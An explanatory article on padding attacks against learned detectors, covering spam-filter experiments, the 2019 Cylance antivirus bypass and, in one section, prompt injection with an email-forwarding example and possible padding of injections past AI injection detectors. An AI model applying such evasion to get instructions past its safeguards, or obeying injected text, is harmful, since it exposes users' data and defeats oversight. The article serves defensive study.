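# Benign-feature padding attacks on learned detectors, from good-word spam to the Cylance bypass

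## How learned detectors score an input, and what padding does to the score

In benign-feature padding, an attacker leaves the harmful part of an input unchanged and adds material that an automated detector associates with harmless inputs, until the detector classifies the whole input as harmless. Spammers did this to email filters by adding ordinary words to their sales pitches. In 2019 researchers did it to Cylance's antivirus product by adding text strings to malicious program files. The same attack may also work against software that guards AI systems from hostile instructions hidden in emails and web pages.

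A detector is a program that labels an input harmful or harmless. A learned detector derives its rule from labeled examples, while an older kind follows a list of rules written by a programmer. A detector's features are the properties it measures, such as a word in an email or a text string in a program file. The payload is the part of the input that does what the attacker wants, such as the sales text and link in a spam email.

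Many useful features are only surface features, which correlate with harm or harmlessness in the training data but don't make an input harmful or harmless. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reported that "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, turned out to be as good an indicator of spam in his filter as any pornographic term. Red text is harmless, but spammers happened to like using it.

### From word counts to a verdict

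The naive Bayes spam filter is the easiest learned detector to take apart. It starts from two sets of emails, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, and counts how often each word turns up in each. For a new message with words $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of spam as $P(\text{spam})\,P(x \mid \text{spam})/P(x)$, and it gives the probability of legitimate mail in the same way. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(x)$ and leaves the odds. The filter then assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail (this is the "naive" part), so the probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its words:

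$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the form that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, use to analyse these filters:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

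The first term reflects the prior odds, meaning how likely a message is to be spam before the filter reads it. Every other term is the weight of one word. The weight is the logarithm of the word's ratio, so it is positive when the word is more common in spam (a ratio above 1) and negative when it is more common in legitimate email (a ratio below 1). The filter adds up the terms and flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

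The full model also has a term for each word that a message lacks. If a word appears in a share $p_s$ of spam and $p_l$ of legitimate mail, adding it to a message replaces $\log\frac{1-p_s}{1-p_l}$ with $\log\frac{p_s}{p_l}$. When $p_s<p_l$, the old term is positive and the new one is negative, so the score falls by a little more than the word's weight alone suggests. Including the terms for missing words never changes whether adding a word raises or lowers the score.

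Graham acknowledges in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that the independence assumption is false, since an email containing "sex" is more likely than most to contain "sexy". Naive filters still work well in practice, but an attacker can exploit the assumption. Each word contributes a fixed amount to the score regardless of the words around it, so a word typical of letters about a school trip counts just as much below an advertisement for pills. The same is true of the other filter that Lowd and Meek studied, a maximum entropy (or logistic regression) model, which learns its weights by a different training method but adds them up in the same way.

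### Two words are enough

Suppose a filter assumes that spam and legitimate email are equally likely and flags any message with more than a 90% probability of being spam, as Graham's filter did. A spam message contains three words that are each eight times more common in spam than in legitimate email, so the odds that it is spam are 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1. The spammer then appends words that are each eight times more common in legitimate email. In base-2 logarithms, each spam word adds 3 to the score, each benign word subtracts 3, and the 90% threshold (odds of 9 to 1) is about 3.17.

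| Message | Score | Odds of spam | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales text alone | 9 | 512 to 1 | 99.8% | Spam |
| With one benign word | 6 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | Spam |
| With two benign words | 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | Passes |

The sales text is the same in all three rows. Different prior odds would only change how many benign words the spammer needs. If the filter assumed four spam messages for every legitimate one, each score would rise by 2 and the spammer would need three benign words instead of two.

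Some real filters make padding more effective by capping the number of words they score, because added words can then displace incriminating ones as well as outweigh them. Graham's filter scored a message only on its fifteen most "interesting" words, those whose individual spam probabilities lay furthest from 0.5. The fifteen he printed for one unusual spam included "madam", "promotion" and "republic" (0.99 each), but also innocent words such as "shortest" and "sorry". The combined probability was 0.9027, barely over his threshold. One more word at 0.01, the lowest value his filter allowed, would have pushed the weakest of the fifteen ("valuable", at 0.82) off the list and also lowered the score directly. On his figures, the combined probability would have dropped to about 2%.

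Graham also printed a spam that got through his filter. By chance it contained "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", all common in his own email, along with the name of a friend. He found this somewhat reassuring because those words would have been neutral for most people, but the message shows that the effect occurs in real mail even when no attacker arranges it.

### Why a detector gives credit for benign features

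A filter that counted only bad words would be immune to all this. The trouble is what it would do to honest mail.

A detector makes a false positive when it flags a harmless input and a false negative when it passes a harmful one. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate email. Graham judged that for most users losing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam, and he designed his filter accordingly. He had earlier spent about six months writing rules by hand to look for signs of spam. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives, but false positives increased as he made his rules stricter to catch the rest.

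A pharmacist's message to a colleague might contain the same three words as the spam in the table. A filter that counts only bad words gives it a score of 9 and blocks it. If the filter also counts six ordinary words at −3 each, the score is −9 and the message gets through. Graham biased his filter further towards accepting mail by doubling every count from his legitimate mail, so a word equally common in both collections got a spam probability of one third instead of one half.

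Spammers exploit that subtraction by adding words that lower the score. The score depends on which words are present, not on who put them there or why. If benign words no longer lowered the score, padding would stop working, but the false positives would return. Only measurement can show how large this tradeoff is for a given detector.

### Padding, disguise and poisoning

Spammers can also lower a score by disguising the bad words, as in "vi@gra", which Lowd and Meek treat as a separate technique from padding. In the worked example, misspelling two of the three bad words would leave odds of 8 to 1, the same as padding did, if the filter treated the unfamiliar spellings as neutral. But disguise changes the payload, which must stay readable. Honest senders also don't write "vi@gra", so a filter that trains on new mail soon gives such a spelling more weight than the original word. It is harder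 for the filter to learn to penalize benign words, because honest senders keep using them.

Padding is a form of evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates evasion, which alters the inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, which interferes with its training. The two are easy to confuse in spam because a poisoned email can look just like a padded one. Both can be full of words from legitimate mail, but padding relies on those words keeping their low spam scores, while poisoning can be used to raise them. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the SpamBayes filter with such emails, wanting the victim to label them as spam and train the filter on them. The ordinary words then got higher spam scores, and the filter began to block legitimate messages.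 Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

### What padding needs in order to succeed

Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The detector credits benign features, so that adding one can lower the harm score.
2. The attacker can add those features without harming the payload.
3. The attacker can find out which features earn credit.
4. No other check catches the padded result.

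Graham's filter lowers an email's spam score when it contains good words, but he still expected the filter to survive. In the FAQ he argued that spammers could not necessarily tune their emails and still say what they wanted, for instance when the message has to carry a link that the filter already recognises. This is a good argument about removing bad words but a weaker one about adding good words, since an email has room for any amount of text below the pitch. A program file can likewise hold data that never runs.

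His main argument was that attackers would not know what to add. Neutral words don't help, and strongly innocent ones, such as friends' nicknames or terms from one's work, differ from one recipient to the next, so he thought spammers couldn't learn them. This argument assumes that each user has a personal filter. A mail provider that trains one filter for everybody loses most of the protection. Padding is also easier for an active attacker, who sends test inputs and sees the verdicts, than for a passive one, who has to guess which features help. Lowd and Meek ran both kinds of attack against shared filters.

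Graham's last defence was the message headers, which record a message's origin and route, and which he expected to look incriminating whatever the body contained. But his filter scored headers as more words in the same sum, so they raise the total that padding must overcome but are not a separate check. SpamAssassin comes closer to having one because, as Nelson and colleagues note, its learned filter is only one component of a broader strategy.

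### Prompt injection and the two places to stop it

A large language model receives its instructions and its working material through the same channel, as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in text the model will read, in order to divert it from its assigned task. The injection is direct when the application's user types it in, and indirect when it arrives in third-party material such as a web page. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains a proposal to meet at 10am, followed by an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address, and the assistant starts forwarding them. The forwarding instruction is the payload, and the line about the meeting is benign text of the kind a padder would add on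 purpose.

Developers can try to stop this before the model acts or in the model itself. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long texts, similarly divides defences into detection-based and prevention-based ones.

A prompt-injection detector is a separate model that scores text for injections before the main model acts on it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) names Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, as a representative case. Classifiers of this type do much the same job as spam filters and make similar errors, including substantial false positives on legitimate questions about prompt injection. However, they are small language models that read words in context, so they do not give each word a fixed weight, and the log-odds sum does not describe how they score text. Experiments are needed to determine whether harmless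 surrounding text still lowers their scores.

Trained injection resistance is the main model's own learned tendency to ignore injected instructions, with no separate detector. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both training and classifiers as shaping what an agent tends to do, not what it is capable of doing. One way to instil this resistance is to train the model on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail. Wallace and colleagues ranked the application's system message above the user, and the user above the output of tools such as web search. For indirect injections, they planted instructions in search results and trained the model to answer as it would have without them.

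A later OpenAI team, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank four roles (system, developer, user, tool) and state the rule formally. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be all possible responses and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the responses that role $i$ would accept. Going down the ranking,

$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

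If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions. If a web page then tells it to reveal the PIN, that instruction conflicts with the system message, so the model should ignore it. Read literally, the rule discards only instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones, so the model could still follow a planted request to add a link to its answer. Wallace and colleagues addressed this by assuming that the model should ignore any instruction found during browsing or tool use.

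Products often combine a detector with trained resistance, so it matters which one a test measured. When Anthropic ran its own adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model without added safeguards, and 1.4% succeeded after the company added improved safeguards, including classifiers. Only the 8.0% figure measures the model's trained resistance alone.

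Training can also teach a model a shortcut, as it can a spam filter. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on surface features and fails when they no longer go along with the label. Guo and colleagues warn that in hierarchy training a model may learn to refuse whenever it sees a password. To discourage this, they included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. These requests guard against refusing too much, but a different test is needed to expose the opposite shortcut, where a model obeys an injection because the injection lacks the usual marks of an attack or sits among reassuring text.

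## Experiments on spam filters padded with words from legitimate email

In December 2002 Graham argued that padding would fail because spammers couldn't find out which words were innocent for a given recipient. Some companies that sold rival kinds of filter said the opposite. As Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, pointed out, opinions tended to follow products. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters weren't Bayesian, claimed that added words got spam past Bayesian filters. Process Software, whose filter was Bayesian, claimed that such tricks had little effect. Graham-Cumming had a side too, since he worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile, but he had also tried to break it. (He uses "poisoning" for any attack with added words, padding included.)

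### Early tests on POPFile, SpamBayes and CRM114

At a 2004 spam conference at MIT, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam, and 0.04% of the modified messages got through. In the active attack, he also included a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when a mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get the spam past POPFile.

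A spammer can learn which words a stranger's filter treats as innocent, but it takes 10,000 messages, far too many for one inbox. The attack also fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. Graham-Cumming called it impractical. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu agreed for single users, but thought the effort might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter configuration.

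Wittel and Wu tested whether a better guess could do the work of feedback. They started from one very short spam, an advertisement for anti-spyware software with a sender, a subject line, a sentence and a link. They added between 10 and 400 words to it, drawn either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. They then ran the versions through SpamBayes and CRM114, two filters that they had prepared with 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. SpamBayes has a third verdict, "unsure", for messages it can't place. Its verdicts on each thousand messages were:

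| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later summarised this as 50 common words getting a spam past SpamBayes, which overstates the attack's success. With 50 words, SpamBayes classified nearly all the messages as unsure and none as legitimate. It took 100 words to get most of them through. Wittel and Wu also added the original spam to SpamBayes's training data. That cut the 943 to 735, but with 200 common words every message still passed.

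CRM114 caught all the spam, whichever kind of word was added. Common words even raised its median spam score, and Wittel and Wu suggested that the added words had formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. If so, a filter that looks at sequences has some protection against word lists, because a random list of common words doesn't resemble the text of a legitimate email. But SpamBayes was trained on all 6,000 messages, while CRM114 was trained only on those it had misclassified, as its documentation recommends. The experiment therefore can't show whether CRM114 did better because it looks at sequences or because it was trained differently.

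According to Graham-Cumming, critics objected that the test message had hardly any headers, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. This is a fair objection to the word counts, because the headers in a normal spam give the filter more evidence, and a spammer would presumably need more than 100 words to outweigh it. It is a weaker objection to the basic finding, since SpamBayes recognised the unpadded message as spam with near certainty. The larger problem is that Wittel and Wu tested only one spam, and they said themselves that the result needed a bigger trial.

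### Lowd and Meek's filters

The larger trial came out of Lowd's summer at Microsoft Research in 2004. Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages from before May 1, 2004, which Hotmail volunteers had labeled as spam or legitimate. They tested on 10,000 messages that a different set of users received in the first week of May. The features were the words and other tokens in each subject line and body, plus properties of the headers. Dropping features that occurred fewer than ten times left just under 290,000.

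The experiments used one naive Bayes filter and one maximum entropy filter, both trained on this data. Each user had labeled too few messages to train a personal filter, so all users shared the same two filters, and Graham's argument is weakest for shared filters.

Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of legitimate email. No user would accept that rate, but part of it came from bad labels, because volunteers clicked the wrong button or disagreed about what spam is. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, padding worked better, presumably because the threshold was higher and a spam message's score didn't have to fall as far to get through.

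The two filters produce scores on different scales, so their weights aren't directly comparable. Lowd and Meek rescaled them. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $T$ is the threshold, the rescaled weight is

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{\text{median}(\text{score}-T)}$$

with the median over all the spam that the filter correctly blocks. The median blocked spam now lies exactly 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 covers 1% of that distance, and any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. Both filters simply add up weights, so the strength of an attack comes down to the average weight of its words. If they average −0.02, the spammer needs 50 of them.

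### Guessing the words

The simplest passive attack, adding random words from a dictionary, backfired. The filters' features included about 23,000 dictionary words whose average weight was positive, so adding random words tended to make a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek's explanation, which follows an earlier observation by Graham-Cumming, is that most email was by then spam and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual dictionary word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate email.

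The next experiment used the most frequent words in ordinary English, taken from Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and posts from Usenet discussion groups. These words did lower the score, but very slowly, and for most sources the spammer needed over 1,000 of them.

What worked was a ratio. Lowd and Meek divided each word's frequency in ordinary English by its frequency in a public archive of spam from April 2004, and took the words with the highest ratios. A naive Bayes filter derives its weights in almost the same way. The spammer can't read other people's mail but can substitute public text for it. The number of words needed to free the median blocked spam was:

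| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes, frequent words | Naive Bayes, best ratios | Maximum entropy, frequent words | Maximum entropy, best ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 112 | 1,420 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 133 | 2,110 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 159 | 1,040 | 256 |
| Usenet posts | 898 | 257 | 845 | 149 |

Lowd and Meek's headline figures for passive attacks, 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, are each the best of four attempts. The news articles worked best against naive Bayes and worst against maximum entropy, and the Usenet posts did the reverse. A spammer who never sees the filter's verdicts can't know which source to use, and a bad choice raises the number of words needed to 257 or 735. The figures are also projections from the typical weight of a word on each list, and some exceed the number of words on the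 list, which was at most 1,000.

Even so, this attack does answer Graham. It uses no private mail and no feedback, and the 150 added words take up only a couple of paragraphs below the sales pitch.

### Searching for the words with test messages

An active attacker can do better by testing words against the filter. But if a spam is far above the threshold, adding one good word doesn't change the verdict, so the attacker learns nothing from the test. Lowd and Meek therefore first found a message close to the threshold.

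The search starts from a message that the filter passes and a spam message that it blocks. The attacker turns the first into the second one word at a time, removing words that the spam lacks and then adding words from the spam, and submits each version to the filter until the verdict flips. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the threshold.

The attacker then takes the barely blocked version and adds one dictionary word at a time. If that version scores 0.001 above the threshold, any word with a weight below −0.001 will get it past the filter, which shows that the word is good. Lowd and Meek call this First-N because it stops after finding the first $n$ good words, whether they are strong or weak.

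Best-N searches for the strongest good words by adding spammy words to the barely blocked message. If the attacker adds a spammy word with a weight of +0.05, only good words stronger than that will still get the message past the filter. Trying spammy words of different weights narrows the list. The method can fail, for example when every spammy word outweighs every good one, but then it does no worse than First-N.

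Lowd and Meek ran each search 100 times against each filter. The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages is too many depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver, but thought even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards only 1,000 accounts. First-N often needed far fewer tests than its average, finding 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 tests in over 60% of runs.

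Graham-Cumming thought that denying spammers any feedback, such as web bugs, mail server error messages and non-delivery notices, would trivially defeat active attacks. That is right for a personal filter, but at a large webmail provider a spammer could open an account, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek also considered a filter that gives deliberately unreliable verdicts, but an attacker can send each test message several times and average the results, and the extra errors also affect legitimate users.

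### Why the more accurate filter was easier to search

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate, but it was also the filter that spam could get past with nine added words from legitimate email.

The difference arises because naive Bayes computes each word's weight from that word's own counts, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to get the labels right. Maximum entropy ended up with more very large weights. Its strongest good feature had a rescaled weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. On this scale, the added features must total −1 to get the median spam past a filter. That takes at least eight features against naive Bayes, whereas the strongest feature against maximum entropy provides 63% of the total by itself.

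The average good feature was almost equally strong in both filters, at −0.023 for maximum entropy and −0.024 for naive Bayes. This explains why naive Bayes was slightly easier to beat with a passive attack, while maximum entropy was easier to beat with an active one. A passive attacker guesses at words and rarely picks the strongest, so the attacker gains little from the maximum entropy filter's extreme weights. An active attacker searches for the words with those weights. Even the crude First-N search needed only 20 words against maximum entropy, while the more thorough Best-N search needed 29 against naive Bayes.

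An obvious remedy is to forbid large weights. Maximum entropy training already discourages them through a prior, which subtracts a penalty from the quantity that training maximises:

$$\sum_{j}\log P(c_j\mid x_j)-\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $c_j$ is the label of training message $x_j$, $\lambda_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prior. Lowd and Meek cut $\sigma^2$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which multiplies the penalty on any given weight by ten. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many test messages. An attack that had needed nine words would then need about 14 to 18, still well below the 29 needed against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that an even tighter prior might help further but make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

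### A limit on how hard the search can be

Best-N is a practical method with no guarantee. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how close an attacker can get to the smallest change that would disguise a message, given a reasonable number of test messages.

Let $x^a$ be the message that the spammer would ideally send, and let the cost $a(x)$ of another message be the number of features in which it differs from $x^a$. If $c(x)=0$ means that the filter passes $x$, the cheapest successful disguise costs

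$$\text{MAC}=\min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

Lowd and Meek proved that, for any filter that adds up fixed weights for words that are present or absent, an attacker can always find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary. The number of test messages required grows polynomially with the number of features, whereas trying every combination of words would require exponentially many.

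The method starts with any message that passes the filter. The attacker lists how it differs from the ideal spam, then shortens the list by undoing an unnecessary change or replacing two changes with a single new one. The search stops when any such step would get the message blocked.

To see why the result can't be more than twice the minimum, suppose that the ideal spam is $g$ above the threshold and that the best disguise uses $m$ changes. Together those lower the score by at least $g$, so the strongest of them lowers it by at least $g/m$. Now suppose the search stopped with more than $2m$ changes. Undoing any one of them gets the message blocked, so the remaining ones, of which there are at least $2m$, lower the score by less than $g$ in total. The two weakest of these must then contribute less than $g/m$ between them. Replacing those two with the strongest change from the best disguise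 would keep the message below the threshold with one change fewer, so the search should not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that appear in both disguises.)

The attacker manages this without learning the whole filter, so keeping the weights secret protects a filter less than one might think. Lowd and Meek showed that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning no efficient general method is known.

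Lowd and Meek also tried the method on the Hotmail filters, in 1,000 runs for each setting, with one spam as the ideal message. With the full dictionary, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. The typical result was within 17% of the optimum, and the worst was 50% above it. The search used a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting it to the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail cut these figures to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguises then took 34 and 12 changes. The spammer could obscure bad words as well as add good ones, so the numbers of changes don't measure padding alone. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the search could not start because no change to the words in the body changed the filter's verdict. Lowd and Meek thought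 a spammer could solve this by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

### Other filters and other mail

The experiments above covered two filters at one provider. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, used about half a million spam messages and as many legitimate ones from many sources. They camouflaged spam by combining it with portions of real legitimate messages, which required no word list. Some of the camouflaged messages contained twice as much spam as legitimate text, and others the reverse.

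In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) report results for four filters: naive Bayes, a support vector machine, LogitBoost and a program called SpamProbe. Each reached an accuracy as high as 98% on normal email, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 75% on messages camouflaged by crudely copying and pasting in words from legitimate email.

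Jorgensen and colleagues tested filters on 36,674 messages from a public 2006 collection. They trained each filter on one period's mail, tested it on the next period's, and added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They set the filters so that 90% of the flagged messages were spam. With 500 words added, the share of spam that naive Bayes caught fell from 98.4% to 50.0%, roughly the result if it had caught all of the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam. The share fell from 98.4% to 53.1% for a support vector machine and from 98.6% to 56.7% for logistic regression (the same model as maximum entropy).

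The padding worked even though only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that these filters used. As in Lowd and Meek's results, naive Bayes did slightly worse than logistic regression when the good words came from frequency ratios rather than from a search of each filter's weights. Jorgensen and colleagues then tested an unrealistically well-informed attacker, who knew the training mail and the features and added every good word to every spam. Each of the three filters caught less than 6% of this spam.

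### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek found that the only effective defence was retraining the filter on the padded messages, after which words that spammers had overused no longer counted as evidence of legitimate email.

To test this, they split their test mail into two sets of 5,000. They padded the spam in the first set with random words from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found, adding one word at a time until the message got through. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the spam as it was. They then retrained the filters on the original training data plus up to 100 copies of this set, so that the 5,000 new messages would have enough weight against the 500,000 old ones. Then they attacked the retrained filters with the second set.

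Before retraining, padding spam with words from the Best-N lists reduced the amount blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked unpadded spam, with a loss of at most 0.15% in any condition.

The result looks better than it is because the second attack drew on the same 1,000 words as the attack the filters had just learned from. A spammer who noticed the change would run a new search on the retrained filter, which Lowd and Meek didn't test. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining can outpace the search for new words. They also chose the number of duplicates that worked best on the test data, which probably improved the figures a little.

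Webb and colleagues had similar success when they trained on half normal and half camouflaged messages and labeled all the camouflaged ones as spam. Jorgensen and colleagues added only ten good words to half of the training spam, and the share of spam that logistic regression caught under the heaviest padding rose by about a third. With 30 words in the training spam, padding made new spam easier to catch. But they warned that this works only if new spam contains the same good words as the training spam.

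Retraining on padded spam may also make a filter flag more legitimate mail, because it raises the spam scores of ordinary words. An attacker who poisons a filter is trying to achieve the same effect. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for both training and testing. In one test, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%, and in another from 94% to 84%. Wittel and Wu had asked for this measurement of how retraining on padded spam affects false positives. Stern, Mason and Shepherd suggested treating common words as neutral because an attacker can easily guess them, but that would also remove some of the evidence that helps legitimate mail pass the filter.

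### What spammers did, and what has changed since

Real spammers almost certainly padded their messages. Lowd and Meek described padding as one of spammers' most common techniques, and Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues said much the same in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007). How often it worked is less clear. In his Virus Bulletin article *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008), Zdziarski recalled that he and most of his colleagues had expected Bayesian filters to beat spam by adapting on their own, but had ended up in a game of cat and mouse. But he wrote that random words and excerpts from books had been "a glorious waste of time", and that spammers had moved on to confusing the part of the filter that splits a message into words.

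The type of padding explains part of the apparent contradiction. Zdziarski was talking about random words and book excerpts, and random words also failed against POPFile and the Hotmail filters. None of these accounts shows spammers using anything like First-N or Best-N. The experiments show what a careful attacker could have done, but most spammers seem to have been less careful.

Filters also stopped relying on the word score alone. In the version of SpamAssassin that Karlberger and colleagues tested, a message counted as spam at 5 points. The Bayesian component could contribute anything from −2.6 to 3.5 points, so perfect padding could lower the total by at most 6.1. A link on a block list of known spam addresses could add more than 10 points, which would keep the message above 7 even with the lowest Bayesian score. Their own attack replaced bad words with synonyms and sometimes misspelled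 them. Out of 100 spam messages, it raised the number that got past DSPAM, a filter that depends mainly on its Bayesian score, from 25 to 56. The number rose only from 25 to 32 for SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 for Gmail.

A block of unrelated words can also reveal that a message is spam. Karlberger and colleagues mention an algorithm by Zdziarski that detects such blocks. In February 2008, Mills, Colvin and colleagues at Microsoft applied for a patent on checking whether the values of a message's features are distributed as they are in spam. Such a check could catch padding because a padded message combines words that strongly indicate spam with words that strongly indicate legitimate email, which few legitimate messages do.

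The word counts from 2004 are therefore little evidence of how a filter in use today would perform. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* states that such results carry over only as far as the filters and the mail are typical. The two filters were trained on Hotmail messages from before May 2004, and neither they nor that mail is typical now. The tests don't show how many words a current filter would require, or whether its other checks would stop the message first. The weakness itself is more general, because the proof about disguising spam with few changes holds for any filter that adds up fixed weights, whatever its training data. Lowd has since reported, from work with Stevens in 2013, that some non-linear classifiers are open to similar attacks.

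In 2005, Lowd and Meek doubted that filters would benefit for long from looking for lists of unrelated words, because a spammer could search the internet for paragraphs rich in the right words or have a language model write sentences around them. Using a language model was the more sophisticated method then, but attackers now have better tools, which probably make it the easier one.

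## The 2019 Cylance bypass and what the analysis of the product showed

Most of the spam experiments used filters that researchers had trained themselves or could download for free. In July 2019, the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber tried padding on a commercial antivirus product, CylancePROTECT. BlackBerry had bought its maker, Cylance, earlier that year for $1.4 billion. Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are pieces of code known from earlier malware. Cylance relied mainly on a neural network that had learned to tell malicious programs from benign ones, and the company claimed it could detect malware years before anyone wrote it.

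Most of what is known about the bypass comes from Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), a blog post by the firm's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, and his colleague Shahar Zini. The analysis, bypass and write-up took them about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They wanted to test a product that depended almost entirely on machine learning, and chose Cylance's because it was well known and easy to download.

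### How the product scored a file

CylancePROTECT logged a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most benign. This scale runs in the opposite direction to the spam scores above, so padding has to raise the score. Ashkenazy and Zini found they could run the scoring component from a small program of their own, where it returned the same score on a scale from −1 to 1. They could then score any file as often as they liked.

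By their account, the engine first reads a Windows program file and records its properties, such as the number and names of its sections, whether its checksum is correct, and how many of the system functions it uses can inject code into other programs. The engine then converts these properties into a feature vector of 7,000 numbers, mostly by looking them up in tables. For example, it compares the file's timestamp with 3,523 date ranges. Each range has an instruction that raises or lowers some of the 7,000 numbers, and another instruction covers timestamps outside all the ranges.

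Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, gave a far larger figure of 4 million features in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Both figures could be right if, as Skylight guessed, Cylance started with a much larger set of features and kept the 7,000 most useful ones.

The rest is arithmetic. The engine rescales the feature vector $x$ and multiplies it by three matrices in turn, applying a squashing function $\phi$ after each multiplication:

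$$h_1=\phi(Ax),\qquad h_2=\phi(Bh_1),\qquad s=\phi(Ch_2)$$

The matrix $A$ turns the 7,000 features into 256 intermediate values, $B$ turns those into another 256, and $C$ turns the second set into the score $s$. These three steps amount to a small neural network with about 1.9 million weights. Skylight took them to be a low-compute approximation of a larger network, which may also be true.

A naive Bayes filter gives each word a fixed weight, but in a network like this one, the effect of a feature depends on what else is in the file, because the squashing functions come between the features and the score. Lowd and Meek's proof that a spammer can always find a disguise that needs few changes therefore doesn't apply to the network, so researchers had to test whether padding worked on it.

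### The exception list

A second mechanism could overrule the network. It used a modified set of features $z$, each centered on zero and confined to values between −3 and 3, and measured the distance from the file to a few dozen stored points called centroids:

$$d(z,c)=\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-c_i)^2}$$

Each centroid $c$ represented a family of similar programs. If a file was close enough to a centroid, the engine gave it that family's label, benign or malicious, regardless of the network's score.

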